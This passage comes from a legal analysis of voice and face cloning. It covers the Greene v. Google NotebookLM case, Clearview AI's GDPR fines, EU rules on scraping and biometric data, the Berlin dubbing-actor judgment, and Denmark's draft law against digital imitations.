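The order settles which court hears the case, and federal judges resolve doubts on that question in favor of state courts. A ruling on the claims themselves followed in the autumn. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported in October that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. Google now has to respond to the allegations, which Greene still has to prove.

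Greene's claim under California's publicity statute may be harder to win than his others. The statute forbids using a person's "voice," but the court in *Midler* held that this means the person's actual voice. The singer who imitated Midler in the Ford commercial used her own voice, so Midler won under judge-made law instead. Greene could have the same difficulty if NotebookLM speaks with a hired actor's voice.

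### Proving whose voice it is

Lovo admitted which recordings it had used. Google denies using Greene's, so he has to rely on the resemblance between the voices, and he offers two kinds of evidence for it.

The first is that people noticed a resemblance. A reviewer at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, wrote that one host "sounded eerily like former 'Morning Edition' host David Greene." But Greene's complaint also quotes a review that doesn't mention him and compares the hosts only to "your typical NPR explainer." These reactions fit Google's account equally well, because an actor who sounds like public radio will remind people of public radio hosts, and Greene was one of the best known. Listeners also make mistakes about voices they have just heard, as they did in about a quarter of VIPBench's trials with two different speakers.

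The second kind of evidence comes from a voice-forensics company. Its software compared NotebookLM's male host with Greene and scored the match at 53% to 60% on a scale from −100% to 100%. The company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two voices belong to the same speaker. It found little or no similarity between the host and other NPR presenters, which makes it less likely that the software was simply responding to a public radio style.

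It doesn't show how often strangers score that high. The sound-alike pairs in Barrington and colleagues' study averaged 0.6. That figure came from other software, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a score near 60% could be ordinary for two men who sound alike. To find out, the company would need to compare the host's voice with those of hundreds of American men close to Greene in age and accent.

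There is also a problem with how Greene came to be the person tested. People noticed him because he sounded like the host, out of all the broadcasters whose voices they knew. Suppose that only one stranger in 1,000 would pass the company's threshold, and that 1,000 male broadcasters are well known enough for somebody to notice a likeness. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of them matches by accident is

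$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

These figures are invented, but they show why a match is much weaker evidence when listeners have already picked out the man than when he is chosen at random.

The company's chief executive also concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice, which a similarity score can't establish. A model can clone a voice it never trained on, so Greene is wrong to argue that his voice couldn't appear in the output unless it had been in the training data.

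Google probably has the best evidence. If an actor recorded the voice, Google should have his contract and studio recordings, and an expert could compare the recordings with NotebookLM's output. Even a close match wouldn't necessarily end the case, because Greene could still win by showing that Google chose or directed its actor to sound like him. Ford's side also used a real singer, and it lost because she had been told to sound like Midler. Ford's agency had asked Midler first, which made its purpose obvious. Greene says that Google never approached him, so he lacks that kind of evidence. If the actor's natural voice happens to sound like Greene's, Greene probably shouldn't win, for the same reason that Lehrman shouldn't be able to sue a newcomer who sounds like him.

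### Owning the recording and owning the voice

Under these two cases, the owner of a posted recording may have a copyright claim if somebody trains on it, and the speaker may have a publicity claim if somebody sells a recognizable imitation. The host is probably both owner and speaker for her solo episodes, though she would have to register them with the Copyright Office before suing for copyright infringement, as Lehrman and Sage did.

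Her guests, by contrast, may have no copyright in their answers. Donald Trump sued the journalist Bob Woodward over the publication of their recorded interviews, claiming a copyright in his answers. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2025, finding "almost no support in the case law" for such a right, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Gardephe Dismisses Trump's Copyright Suit Over the Trump Tapes*. Employees usually have no claim either, because their employer owns the copyright in what they record for work. A radio station can therefore license a presenter's whole archive for training without infringing any copyright of his, but it can't necessarily license a clone of him.

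The music industry has split in the same way. Sony Music, which owns recordings, is suing the music generator Udio for training on millions of them. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss its claim that Udio had evaded YouTube's barriers to downloading (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Jason Isbell and the other musicians suing Suno make no copyright claims in their November complaint, relying instead on publicity rights and Illinois's voiceprint law (AIAIAI.FYI, *Creative & media*).

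Even a copyright owner can't count on winning a training case. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use, but JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) warns that such rulings depend on the facts and don't protect developers who got their data unlawfully. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence for a legal search tool trained on Westlaw's case summaries, but noted that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

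### Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES bill

Legislators have mostly made the same distinction, regulating clones but not training. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, expressly including simulations of it. It also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. That would probably cover a speech model fitted to the host and shared on a website, but probably not a base model that can copy anybody. Nothing in the Act prohibits training a base model on her episodes.

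The NO FAKES Act, which a bipartisan group in Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right across the United States. It would make people liable for publishing a realistic digital replica of someone without permission, and for offering products designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of specific people. Websites would have to take replicas down when notified. The bill has exceptions for uses such as news and parody, and it doesn't regulate training. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

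California and New York have also passed laws for performers like Lehrman and Sage. Since January 2025, both states have refused to enforce certain contract terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica, if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. These laws cover contracts, so they don't help a speaker whose recordings a stranger downloaded without an agreement.

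| Law | Training a base model | Cloning one person in private | Publishing or selling the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Possibly covered, but only the owner of the recording can sue | Possibly covered, since it involves copying a sample | Not covered if the clone only imitates |
| New York's publicity law | Untested, but hard to fit because no one speaker is recognizable | Not covered | Covered, for advertising or trade |
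| *Midler* (California) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, for deliberate commercial imitation of a widely known voice |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Not covered | Not covered, though distributing a tool made for it can be | Covered |
| NO FAKES bill | Not covered | Not covered, though offering a tool made for it would be | Covered |

*Midler* is the least useful of these to ordinary people because it protects only widely known voices. A company in California could clone the voice of a man whose only public recording is a wedding speech, use it in a commercial, and face no claim under that ruling. He might still sue under the state's publicity statute, which doesn't require fame, but he would have to persuade a judge that a synthetic copy counts as his actual voice.

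## Clearview AI and European data protection law on scraped faces

Someone whose only public recording is a wedding speech is better protected in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the copying, storing and publishing of information about any identifiable living person, famous or not. Europeans can therefore object when someone copies their recordings, whatever the copies are used for. Regulators have tested this most thoroughly against Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs from the open web to build a face-recognition service. Clearview identifies people rather than imitating them, but its main justification, that the pictures were already public, is the one a cloning company would offer.

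### What Clearview does, and what it was fined

Clearview's software copies photographs from websites and social networks, turns each face into a list of numbers, and stores the list with the address of the page. When a customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of a stranger, the software returns the closest matches with links to the pages, which often name the person. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said the collection held more than 30 billion photographs, almost four for every person alive.

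| Regulator | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

For a company of Clearview's size, €20 million is the most the GDPR allows for a single infringement. The regulators gave similar reasons. Clearview had no one's consent and no other legal basis, processed biometric data without a valid exception, and failed to inform people or to answer properly when they asked what it held on them. The French regulator, CNIL, stressed that people who put pictures on websites don't expect a company to feed those pictures into a facial recognition system for the police. Regulators in Austria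 and Hamburg upheld complaints from individuals without imposing fines.

Clearview doesn't appear to have paid any of this money. It says it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and it called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. The Dutch regulator responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Regulators have had more success against Clearview's customers in their own countries. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the police 2.5 million kronor for using the service.

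### The British case

Clearview fought its British fine in court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had fined the company for scraping UK residents' pictures into a database that any Clearview customer could search, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The ICO also ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had, as Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* explains.

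The courts have so far dealt only with whether the ICO had power over Clearview. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that it did not, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. The law applies to a company with no European office if its processing relates to monitoring people's behavior in Europe, and the tribunal accepted that Clearview's did, even though its customers did the monitoring. But those customers were foreign governments. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that European data protection law does not cover foreign governments' activities, and the tribunal extended this exclusion to Clearview because it worked for them.

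The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) notes that the tribunal confirmed the ICO's power to issue the fine but sent back the question of whether the fine should stand. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, which doesn't seem to have ruled yet. More than four years after the fine, no British court has decided whether Clearview may scrape faces.

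These rulings would be of limited help to the podcast host. Suppose she lives in Dublin and a company in San Francisco trains a speech model on her show. Training a model doesn't monitor anyone, so the monitoring argument used against Clearview wouldn't work. The GDPR would apply only if the company had a European office, or if it offered its products to people in Europe and the training related to that offer. Most large developers want European customers, so the GDPR can reach them, but it might not reach a small team that gives away model weights.

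### When a face or voice becomes biometric data

A photograph of the host and a recording of her voice are both personal data, but neither is automatically biometric data. Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data are biometric when they result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics and can uniquely identify that person. The lists of numbers Clearview computes from photographs of faces plainly meet this definition.

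Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. So a voice model can contain biometric data and still fall outside the prohibition if nobody uses it to identify the speaker. Two German legal opinions from 2026 differ on whether voice clones fall outside it for this reason.

The dispute began with a contract clause that lets Netflix train AI on the recordings of German dubbing actors. In February the law firm Spirit Legal attacked the clause in a legal opinion, arguing that the human voice is biometric data and that training a model to reproduce individual actors falls under Article 9. The actors' union BFFS had agreed AI rules with Netflix. To defend that agreement, it published a reply by Artur-Axel Wandtke, an emeritus law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, that took a narrower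 view of its members' data protection rights.

In *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal*, Wandtke accepts much of the firm's first point. A recording exists before any technical processing, so it isn't biometric in itself. But a system trained to recognize or reproduce particular voices extracts individual features from recordings, and those features are biometric data. A general speech model instead learns sounds and speech melody common to many people. It could still memorize individuals, so he assumes in the actors' favor that it can contain biometric data too, but adds that this depends on how the model is built.

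Wandtke rejects the point about Article 9. He argues that a studio using a cloned voice for a film role wants the audience to hear the character and does not aim to identify the actor. Spirit Legal had relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on data about health and sex life, where it was enough that the information could be linked to a person. Wandtke replies that Article 9 has no purpose requirement for those categories but does have one for biometric data. His reading fits the text better, since the words about purpose would otherwise have no effect.

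However, Wandtke makes an exception for voices chosen because listeners recognize them. He thinks this is rare in dubbing, but podcast hosts' voices are usually cloned for this reason, to reach an audience that knows them. A court might still hold that a listener recognizing a voice is different from software singling out a person, as a fingerprint scanner does. No ruling seems to have settled this.

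Article 9's prohibition probably doesn't cover the base training run, because the run's purpose is to produce a general model. The prohibition is more likely to cover data preparation. Emilia's software computes speaker embeddings to separate the host from her guests, and it is arguable whether sorting the voices in one episode counts as uniquely identifying anyone. If a company kept the embeddings and used them to find the host in other people's files, it would be doing with voices what Clearview does with faces, and Article 9 would clearly apply.

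### Legitimate interests

Even without biometric data, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. Scrapers can't ask millions of people for consent, so private developers usually rely on "legitimate interests." The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, explains how in the draft EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The EDPB took comments on the draft until October 30, 2026, so the final version may differ. A developer has to meet three conditions:

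1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The processing is necessary for it, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

According to the EDPB, people don't consent to scraping by putting their data on an open web page. The absence of a robots.txt file, which lists what automated programs should leave alone on a site, isn't consent either.

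Publication does count in the balance, though, because it affects what people can reasonably expect. Someone who makes her own data visible to everyone is more likely to expect others to process it. For example, the EDPB says users can expect developers to train on what they upload if the platform is open, doesn't prohibit scraping and warns them that it may happen, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and states that it doesn't allow AI training.

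Both examples apply to the host. Her podcast feed is meant for apps to download automatically, but YouTube, where she posts video versions, prohibits scraping in its terms. Under the EDPB's approach, her expectations about the same conversation could depend on which copy the developer took.

In one of the EDPB's examples, an organization collects many public voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the training data or limit malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the organization can't rely on legitimate interests. This is the closest any European regulator has come to answering the question about base models, and the answer depends on the safeguards. A company that scraped the host's show and took no precautions would be acting unlawfully.

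In the draft, the EDPB thinks a text developer would generally pass if it uses only content people have manifestly made public, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorization, restricts harmful output, lists its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. The draft has no example of a voice company that passes, and some of these measures are harder for speech. Zyphra can't restrict what people generate with ZONOS3-Mini once they have the weights, and Emilia's maintainers have little control over clips that people have downloaded. The EDPB treats a scraper and a developer who reuses the data as separately responsible, so a company in Berlin couldn't excuse itself by saying that a group in Shenzhen had collected the audio.

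Necessity could also be a problem. He and colleagues found that the gains from more data leveled off, so a developer who scrapes millions of hours of recordings would have to explain why a smaller or licensed collection wouldn't be enough.

Developers also have to inform the people whose data they collect, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In another of the EDPB's examples, a developer scrapes posts by 5,000 people whose names and email addresses are visible, and has to write to each of them. Podcast feeds often include a contact address, so a developer that scrapes a few thousand shows might have to email the hosts, though it could hardly find every guest. For larger collections, a public notice with a list of sources may be enough.

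The host could object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but objecting after training may not help her much, since the EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily remove data from a trained model. The EDPB therefore suggests an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins. In 2025, CNIL published guidance that accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for scraping, while asking developers to set precise collection criteria and leave out sites that object.

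Cloning the host is much harder to justify. It usually fails the second condition, because asking her is easy, and the EDPB lists deepfakes among the harms that weigh against a developer. Research on fraud more easily meets the first condition, because the EDPB counts detecting fraudulent content as a legitimate interest, but a project like VIPBench would still have to meet the second. The GDPR doesn't apply if a fan clones her voice at home to read him the weather, because it exempts purely personal or household activity, but he would lose that exemption if he posted the file publicly.

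### Data a person has "manifestly made public"

Article 9 lifts its prohibition for data "manifestly made public by the data subject," meaning the person the data are about. Scrapers cannot rely on this exception, for two reasons.

The GDPR's exception for sensitive data that has been made public applies only if the person the data describes made it public. Clearview's scraper copied people's own uploads along with pictures posted by friends, employers, newspapers and wedding guests, which the people shown may not know about. A photograph rarely shows who chose to publish it. The Court of Justice reads the exception strictly. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it asked whether the person had intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Clicking a "like" button was not enough unless the user had knowingly chosen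 settings that made it visible to everyone.

The other problem is that the host made her portrait public but never published the list of numbers that Clearview's software would compute from it. The EDPB concluded in its 2023 guidelines on police use of facial recognition that a person who publishes a photograph doesn't also publish the biometric data someone can extract from it. On this reading, the exception would almost never apply to biometric data, since hardly anyone publishes a face template, but it would still cover many disclosures about religion, politics, health and the other categories in Article 9.

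A 2024 judgment concerned a situation much like the host's. The privacy activist Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation on a public panel, and the organizers published the recording as a podcast. The Court of Justice accepted that he might have made this fact manifestly public, but held that his statement did not permit Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, gathered elsewhere, for personalized advertising.

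For base training, the exception probably covers what the host has said about herself in her own episodes. If she talked about her cancer treatment, a developer doesn't break Article 9 by processing that passage, though it still needs a legal basis such as legitimate interests. If a guest mentioned the host's treatment without asking her, the exception wouldn't apply until she chose to publish the episode. It is harder to say whether the exception covers what a guest says about himself. The host uploaded the episode, but the guest agreed to speak on a public show, which one could reasonably call his own affirmative act. It would be a stretch to say the same of someone recorded at the next table.

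A developer can't check every hour of audio for such remarks. The EDPB proposes borrowing from a ruling on search engines, so that sensitive data collected by accident wouldn't automatically make the scraping unlawful. The developer would have to filter beforehand, delete any sensitive data it finds and keep whatever remains out of the model's output. The proposal wouldn't cover sensitive data the developer looks for on purpose. The Emilia2 team's software labels speakers by accent, which may reveal ethnic origin, so a European developer doing the same would struggle to argue that it collected that data by accident.

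The exception helps even less with cloning. If Article 9 applies at all, it applies to the features extracted from the host's voice, and she has published the episodes but not those features. If Article 9 doesn't apply, as Wandtke would argue for an ordinary dubbing role, the exception isn't needed, but the clone must still pass the legitimate interests test.

### Is the finished model personal data?

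In December 2024 the EDPB concluded in an opinion on AI models that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR can still apply after training. Developers had argued that it no longer applies because a model holds only statistics, and the Illinois lawsuits raised a similar question. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant, given the means someone could reasonably be expected to use. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

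That leaves open the status of a base model trained on the host's show, and a developer that wants to call it anonymous has to document why. The status of a model fitted to one person is clearer. The EDPB's example of a model that can't be anonymous is a generator fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice. If a fan built such a model from the host's 200 hours of recordings and shared it on a website, he would be distributing her personal data, even if nobody had used it to generate speech yet.

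Regulators can order a developer to delete an unlawfully collected dataset, or even the model. But if the developer unlawfully trains a model that is anonymous, the GDPR wouldn't apply to its later use. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to prevent memorization, which also benefits the speakers. The host, however, would get nothing for the original violation unless she complained.

### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

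Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras, a prohibition that seems written with Clearview in mind. The ban involves no balancing test and applies even if people posted the pictures themselves. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

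According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban doesn't cover voice samples, or face images scraped to train a generator of fictitious people. A company could therefore build a search engine for voices without violating this article, though Article 9 of the GDPR would still restrict it. The ban protects the host's portrait from a new Clearview operating in Europe, but not from someone using the picture to train an image generator. The ban may not apply to Clearview itself, since the AI Act mostly covers systems sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there.

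### Proposals to make training easier

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c would name legitimate interests as a basis for developing and operating AI. Another provision would allow sensitive data that turn up incidentally in training. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported both.

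Member states have changed their minds about the first. In April 2026 they explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Agence Europe also reported that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had favored the change if it came with safeguards. By October 21 the states had agreed on a version now numbered 88 bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The German objections he describes mostly concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

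Readers of the text disagree about how much it would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and warns that companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights. It adds that the safeguards in the text, including the right to object, already exist. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) is less alarmed, arguing that developers already rely on legitimate interests and that, because the new article refers to that basis, the balancing against people's interests would remain. If KIberblick is right, a voice company without safeguards would still fail that balancing test, but if noyb is right, the host would have little left except her right to object.

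Neither reading helps Clearview much. The October text allows sensitive data only when it remains incidentally, and developers must delete it when they find it. Clearview computes face data on purpose. Someone who extracts the host's voiceprint to identify her would be in the same position.

According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added a rule on pseudonymized data. Such data would not count as personal when held by a third party who can't identify the people behind it. Speech developers may want to rely on this rule, because datasets like Emilia already replace names with speaker numbers. The rule shouldn't apply to podcast clips, though, since anyone can match them to the public feed.

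None of this is law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that the groups in the European Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating the final text with the member states.

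## The Berlin dubbing-actor judgment and Denmark's bill on digital imitations

The GDPR controls what companies do with recordings, but someone who hears a clone of her voice narrating a stranger's video may care more about the video than the data. In Germany she can rely on her personality right, which protects a person's identity under civil law. A Berlin court applied that right to an AI voice in August 2025, and Danish politicians want to create a similar protection by statute.

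### The German voice of Bruce Willis

Manfred Lehmann dubs Bruce Willis's films into German and also records audiobooks and commercials. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers used an AI voice to narrate two videos mocking the German government of the time. Commenters took the voice for that of Willis's dubbing actor, and some named Lehmann. Both videos directed viewers to the YouTuber's online shop, which sold "woke zero" T-shirts.

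Lehmann's lawyer wrote to the YouTuber in September 2023. The YouTuber promised to stop using the voice but refused to pay, so Lehmann sued for €2,000 per video. The published judgment leaves out the actor's name, but the law firm HÄRTING gives it.

The YouTuber argued that he had only picked a heroic-sounding voice suggested by his software, that he had paid for the right to use it, and that the public would connect it with Willis, not Lehmann. The regional court rejected all of these arguments on August 20, 2025 (LG Berlin II, 2025, case 2 O 202/24).

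Germany has a statute on portraits but none on voices. The judges therefore relied on the general personality right, which German courts have developed from the constitution. It lets people decide whether, and on what terms, others may use their identity commercially. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had recognized in a 1999 ruling about the actress Marlene Dietrich that a voice, like a name or a portrait, can have considerable commercial value.

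The judges agreed with the YouTuber that the voice wasn't literally Lehmann's, but they saw no legal difference between a clone and a human impersonator. In 1989, a year after *Midler*, a Hamburg court had heard a case about an impersonator of the late comedian Heinz Erhardt and had treated using a well-known voice in advertising as no less serious than using a name or picture.

The deciding factor was that a significant part of the audience would think Willis's dubbing actor had spoken the commentary, and so had agreed to lend his voice, even if they didn't know Lehmann's name. The judges thought it far-fetched that anyone would believe they were hearing Willis himself, since Germans know that other actors dub his films.

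The judges relied on their own knowledge of Lehmann's film voice and on viewers' comments, without forensic software. Similar reactions are weak evidence in Greene's case against Google, but in Berlin the listeners' mistake was itself the injury, so their skill at identifying voices hardly mattered. That standard could be unfair to a narrator who happens to sound like Lehmann, although the judges' emphasis on deliberate resemblance should protect him. The judges didn't explain whether the YouTuber or the company that made the voice had intended the resemblance.

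### Satire, art and data protection

The judges accepted that the videos had some satirical content, but the YouTuber was mocking the government, not Lehmann or Willis, and he used a famous voice to attract viewers to his videos and his shop. The judges contrasted this with cases in which the celebrity is the target, such as a 2006 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice let the car rental company Sixt joke in an advertisement about Oskar Lafontaine's resignation as finance minister.

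The court also rejected the YouTuber's arguments from freedom of expression and artistic freedom, because he could criticize the government just as well without Lehmann's voice. The judges left open whether artistic freedom could ever justify publishing a clone that sounds like the person's genuine words.

The judges' emphasis on commerce is the less convincing part of their reasoning, since many satirists live off advertising or merchandise and satirical magazines charge for copies. The better argument is that Lehmann had nothing to do with the joke, yet viewers could conclude that he shared the YouTuber's politics. The judges also faulted the YouTuber for not labeling the voice as AI-generated.

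Data protection law led to the same result. If distributing the clone counted as processing personal data, it was unlawful, because Lehmann hadn't consented and the YouTuber's interests didn't outweigh his. The GDPR's allowances for art and journalism didn't apply.

It didn't matter that the defendant had paid the software provider, because nobody had shown that Lehmann allowed the provider to create the voice and pass it on for advertising. Someone who buys a voice from a catalogue therefore can't assume that the provider had the right to sell it.

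### What a cloned voice costs

Lehmann won under the German law of unjust enrichment. Someone who uses another person's identity commercially without permission has to pay what a license would have cost, even if that person would never have granted one. This kind of claim doesn't require fault, so a customer who innocently picked a cloned voice could owe the money too.

To set the amount, the judges heard an agent who had booked Lehmann for years. The agent called him the most-booked advertising voice in Germany and put his minimum fee for commercials with pictures at about €1,800, for limited use. The YouTuber had a large channel and had set no end date for his use of the voice, so the judges found at least €2,000 per video appropriate. They couldn't award more because Lehmann hadn't asked for more. He received €4,000 plus €1,155.80 for his lawyer.

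The podcast host would have a harder time with this method. She has no agent to testify to her rates, so a court would have to guess what fee reasonable people would have agreed on for a voice that a few thousand listeners know. If the guess came to €100, someone who wanted her voice could save money by taking it and paying only if she sued. HÄRTING suggests that courts may decide differently when listeners can't connect the voice with a known person. The man whose only public recording is a wedding speech might get nothing, since strangers who heard his clone wouldn't think anyone in particular had endorsed the video.

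### How the software learned the voice

The judges made no finding about training. According to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*, the decision doesn't identify the AI tool, and Lehmann didn't sue its developer. The developer could have cloned his voice from a few seconds of a film or trained a model on hours of his audiobooks, or the software might have generated a "heroic" voice that happened to sound like his. These possibilities didn't affect the result, which depended on what viewers heard.

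The judges' remark that the provider lacked permission suggests they would also expect consent from someone who clones a particular person and sells the clone. The remark doesn't help a speaker who objects to base-model training, where no audience hears an imitation. The judges also didn't discuss whether Lehmann's work was fair game on the grounds that so much of it was already public.

### What Denmark's bill would do

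In June 2025 Denmark's government and six other parties agreed to ban sharing realistic digital imitations without consent. The first draft of the law, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, set March 31, 2026 as the start date, and a later version that Denmark sent to the European Commission set July 1. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal in June, and both dates passed without a law.

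On October 8 the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a new bill in Parliament. She hopes it will take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Parliament doesn't seem to have voted on it by early December, so the protections are not yet law.

The version sent to the Commission, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, contains two separate protections. Under both, nobody may make a realistic, digitally generated imitation available to the public without consent, and the protection lasts until 50 years after the year of the person's death. They differ in other ways:

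| | Performers (Section 65a) | Everyone (Section 73a) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A performance or an artist's act | Appearance, voice and other physical characteristics |
| Who can rely on it | Nationals and residents of the European Economic Area | Anyone, including foreigners |
| Exceptions | Many of the Copyright Act's ordinary exceptions | Satire and criticism, within limits, and some news reporting |
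| Remedies in the Copyright Act | Damages and removal | Removal |

The host would probably have to rely on Section 73a, because chatting with guests is unlikely to count as a performance. She could demand removal under that section, but she would need another law to claim money. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* adds that infringements carry no criminal penalties under the Copyright Act, so victims have to pursue them through the civil courts.

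The politicians are mostly counting on platforms rather than courts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can report illegal content to a platform, but they have to explain why it is illegal, which can be hard under existing Danish law. The crime of identity theft covers deepfakes only if the manipulation is improper, and victims usually have to bring the prosecution themselves. Under Section 73a, the host would only need to explain that the clip is a realistic imitation of her and that she didn't agree to it. Platforms that persistently ignore their duties risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue.

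Karttunen points out in the European Parliament briefing *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* that the largest platforms would have to block such content only in Denmark. A clone of a Dane could stay online for viewers in Sweden.

### Free expression

Section 73a exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of those in power or of society. The exemption does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, reputation or property. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes similar limits in the October bill.

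The Danish People's Party and Liberal Alliance stayed out of the 2025 agreement. They had also refused to join an earlier voluntary one, which Morten Messerschmidt, who leads the People's Party, called a restriction on ordinary political humor. He wanted wide latitude for anyone who isn't misleading people, according to DKNyt's *Ny aftale skal bremse demokratisk problematiske deepfakes*. The same article describes a video, labeled as AI-made, with a joke that the government had abolished one public holiday and would now get rid of Whitsun, Easter and Christmas.

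The new draft would probably protect that joke, but satirists can't be sure where the limit lies. The Danish legal think tank Justitia objected that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law, and the minister was asked in the Danish parliament's Culture Committee (*Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*) how the government would prevent unintended effects on free speech. Satire nearly always involves false statements, and good satire often damages its target's reputation, so a politician could argue that a damaging parody falls outside the exemption.

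Supporters can reply that the limit requires a specific and serious danger, which excludes mere embarrassment. The draft also leaves satirists free to use cartoons and human impersonators. Stampe admits that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her appearing to speak. She told B.T. that she found this a serious violation even if the maker calls it satire.

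Few of these disputes will reach court, however. A platform employee will usually decide first, and removing a borderline parody is safer for the platform than defending it. The uploader can contest the removal under the Digital Services Act, but a joke about this week's news may have lost its point by the time the uploader wins. This is the bill's most serious free-speech problem, and a clearer definition of misinformation would only partly solve it.

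The Danish draft might also treat the YouTuber who used Lehmann's voice more leniently than the Berlin court did. It exempts imitations that mainly express satire or criticism of power, even if the person imitated isn't the target. Lehmann could argue that the script was satirical but the imitation wasn't, since the voice served only as attractive narration. Danish courts should probably accept that argument, because otherwise anyone with a political message could use the host's voice to deliver it.

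The exemption may also be too narrow for serious work. A documentary maker who uses a clone to read a dead politician's letters isn't joking and may not be criticizing anyone. She might need permission, presumably from the heirs, even if the film labeled the voice as synthetic. If the politician died in 2030, the protection would last until the end of 2080.

### A right that stays with the person, or one she can sell

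Denmark chose to put these protections in its Copyright Act, which many critics consider the wrong place. COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that the Commission made the same criticism. Copyright exists to support markets for creative work, and people don't create their own faces in that sense. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the Danish plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A member of Parliament asked the minister, in a question published by Folketinget, why a law against sharing imitations belonged in a system built to encourage sharing through licenses.

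Karttunen notes that Danish officials reply that they don't mean to give citizens a new copyright. That is a reasonable answer, but putting the protections in the Copyright Act can still have practical effects. The performers' protection in Section 65a incorporates the Act's general rules on transferring and inheriting rights, so a dubbing actor could probably sign his protection over to a studio. Section 73a does not incorporate those rules and requires the consent of "the person being imitated."

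A right that people can sell has advantages. A company that owns the exclusive right to an actor's clone has a reason to pay well for it and to pursue imitators, which a single actor can rarely afford. But people may sell too early and for too little. Lovo's people got Lehrman's recordings for $1,200. A new podcaster might sign a network's standard contract without noticing a clause that transfers her voice "in all media," and then need the network's permission to clone herself.

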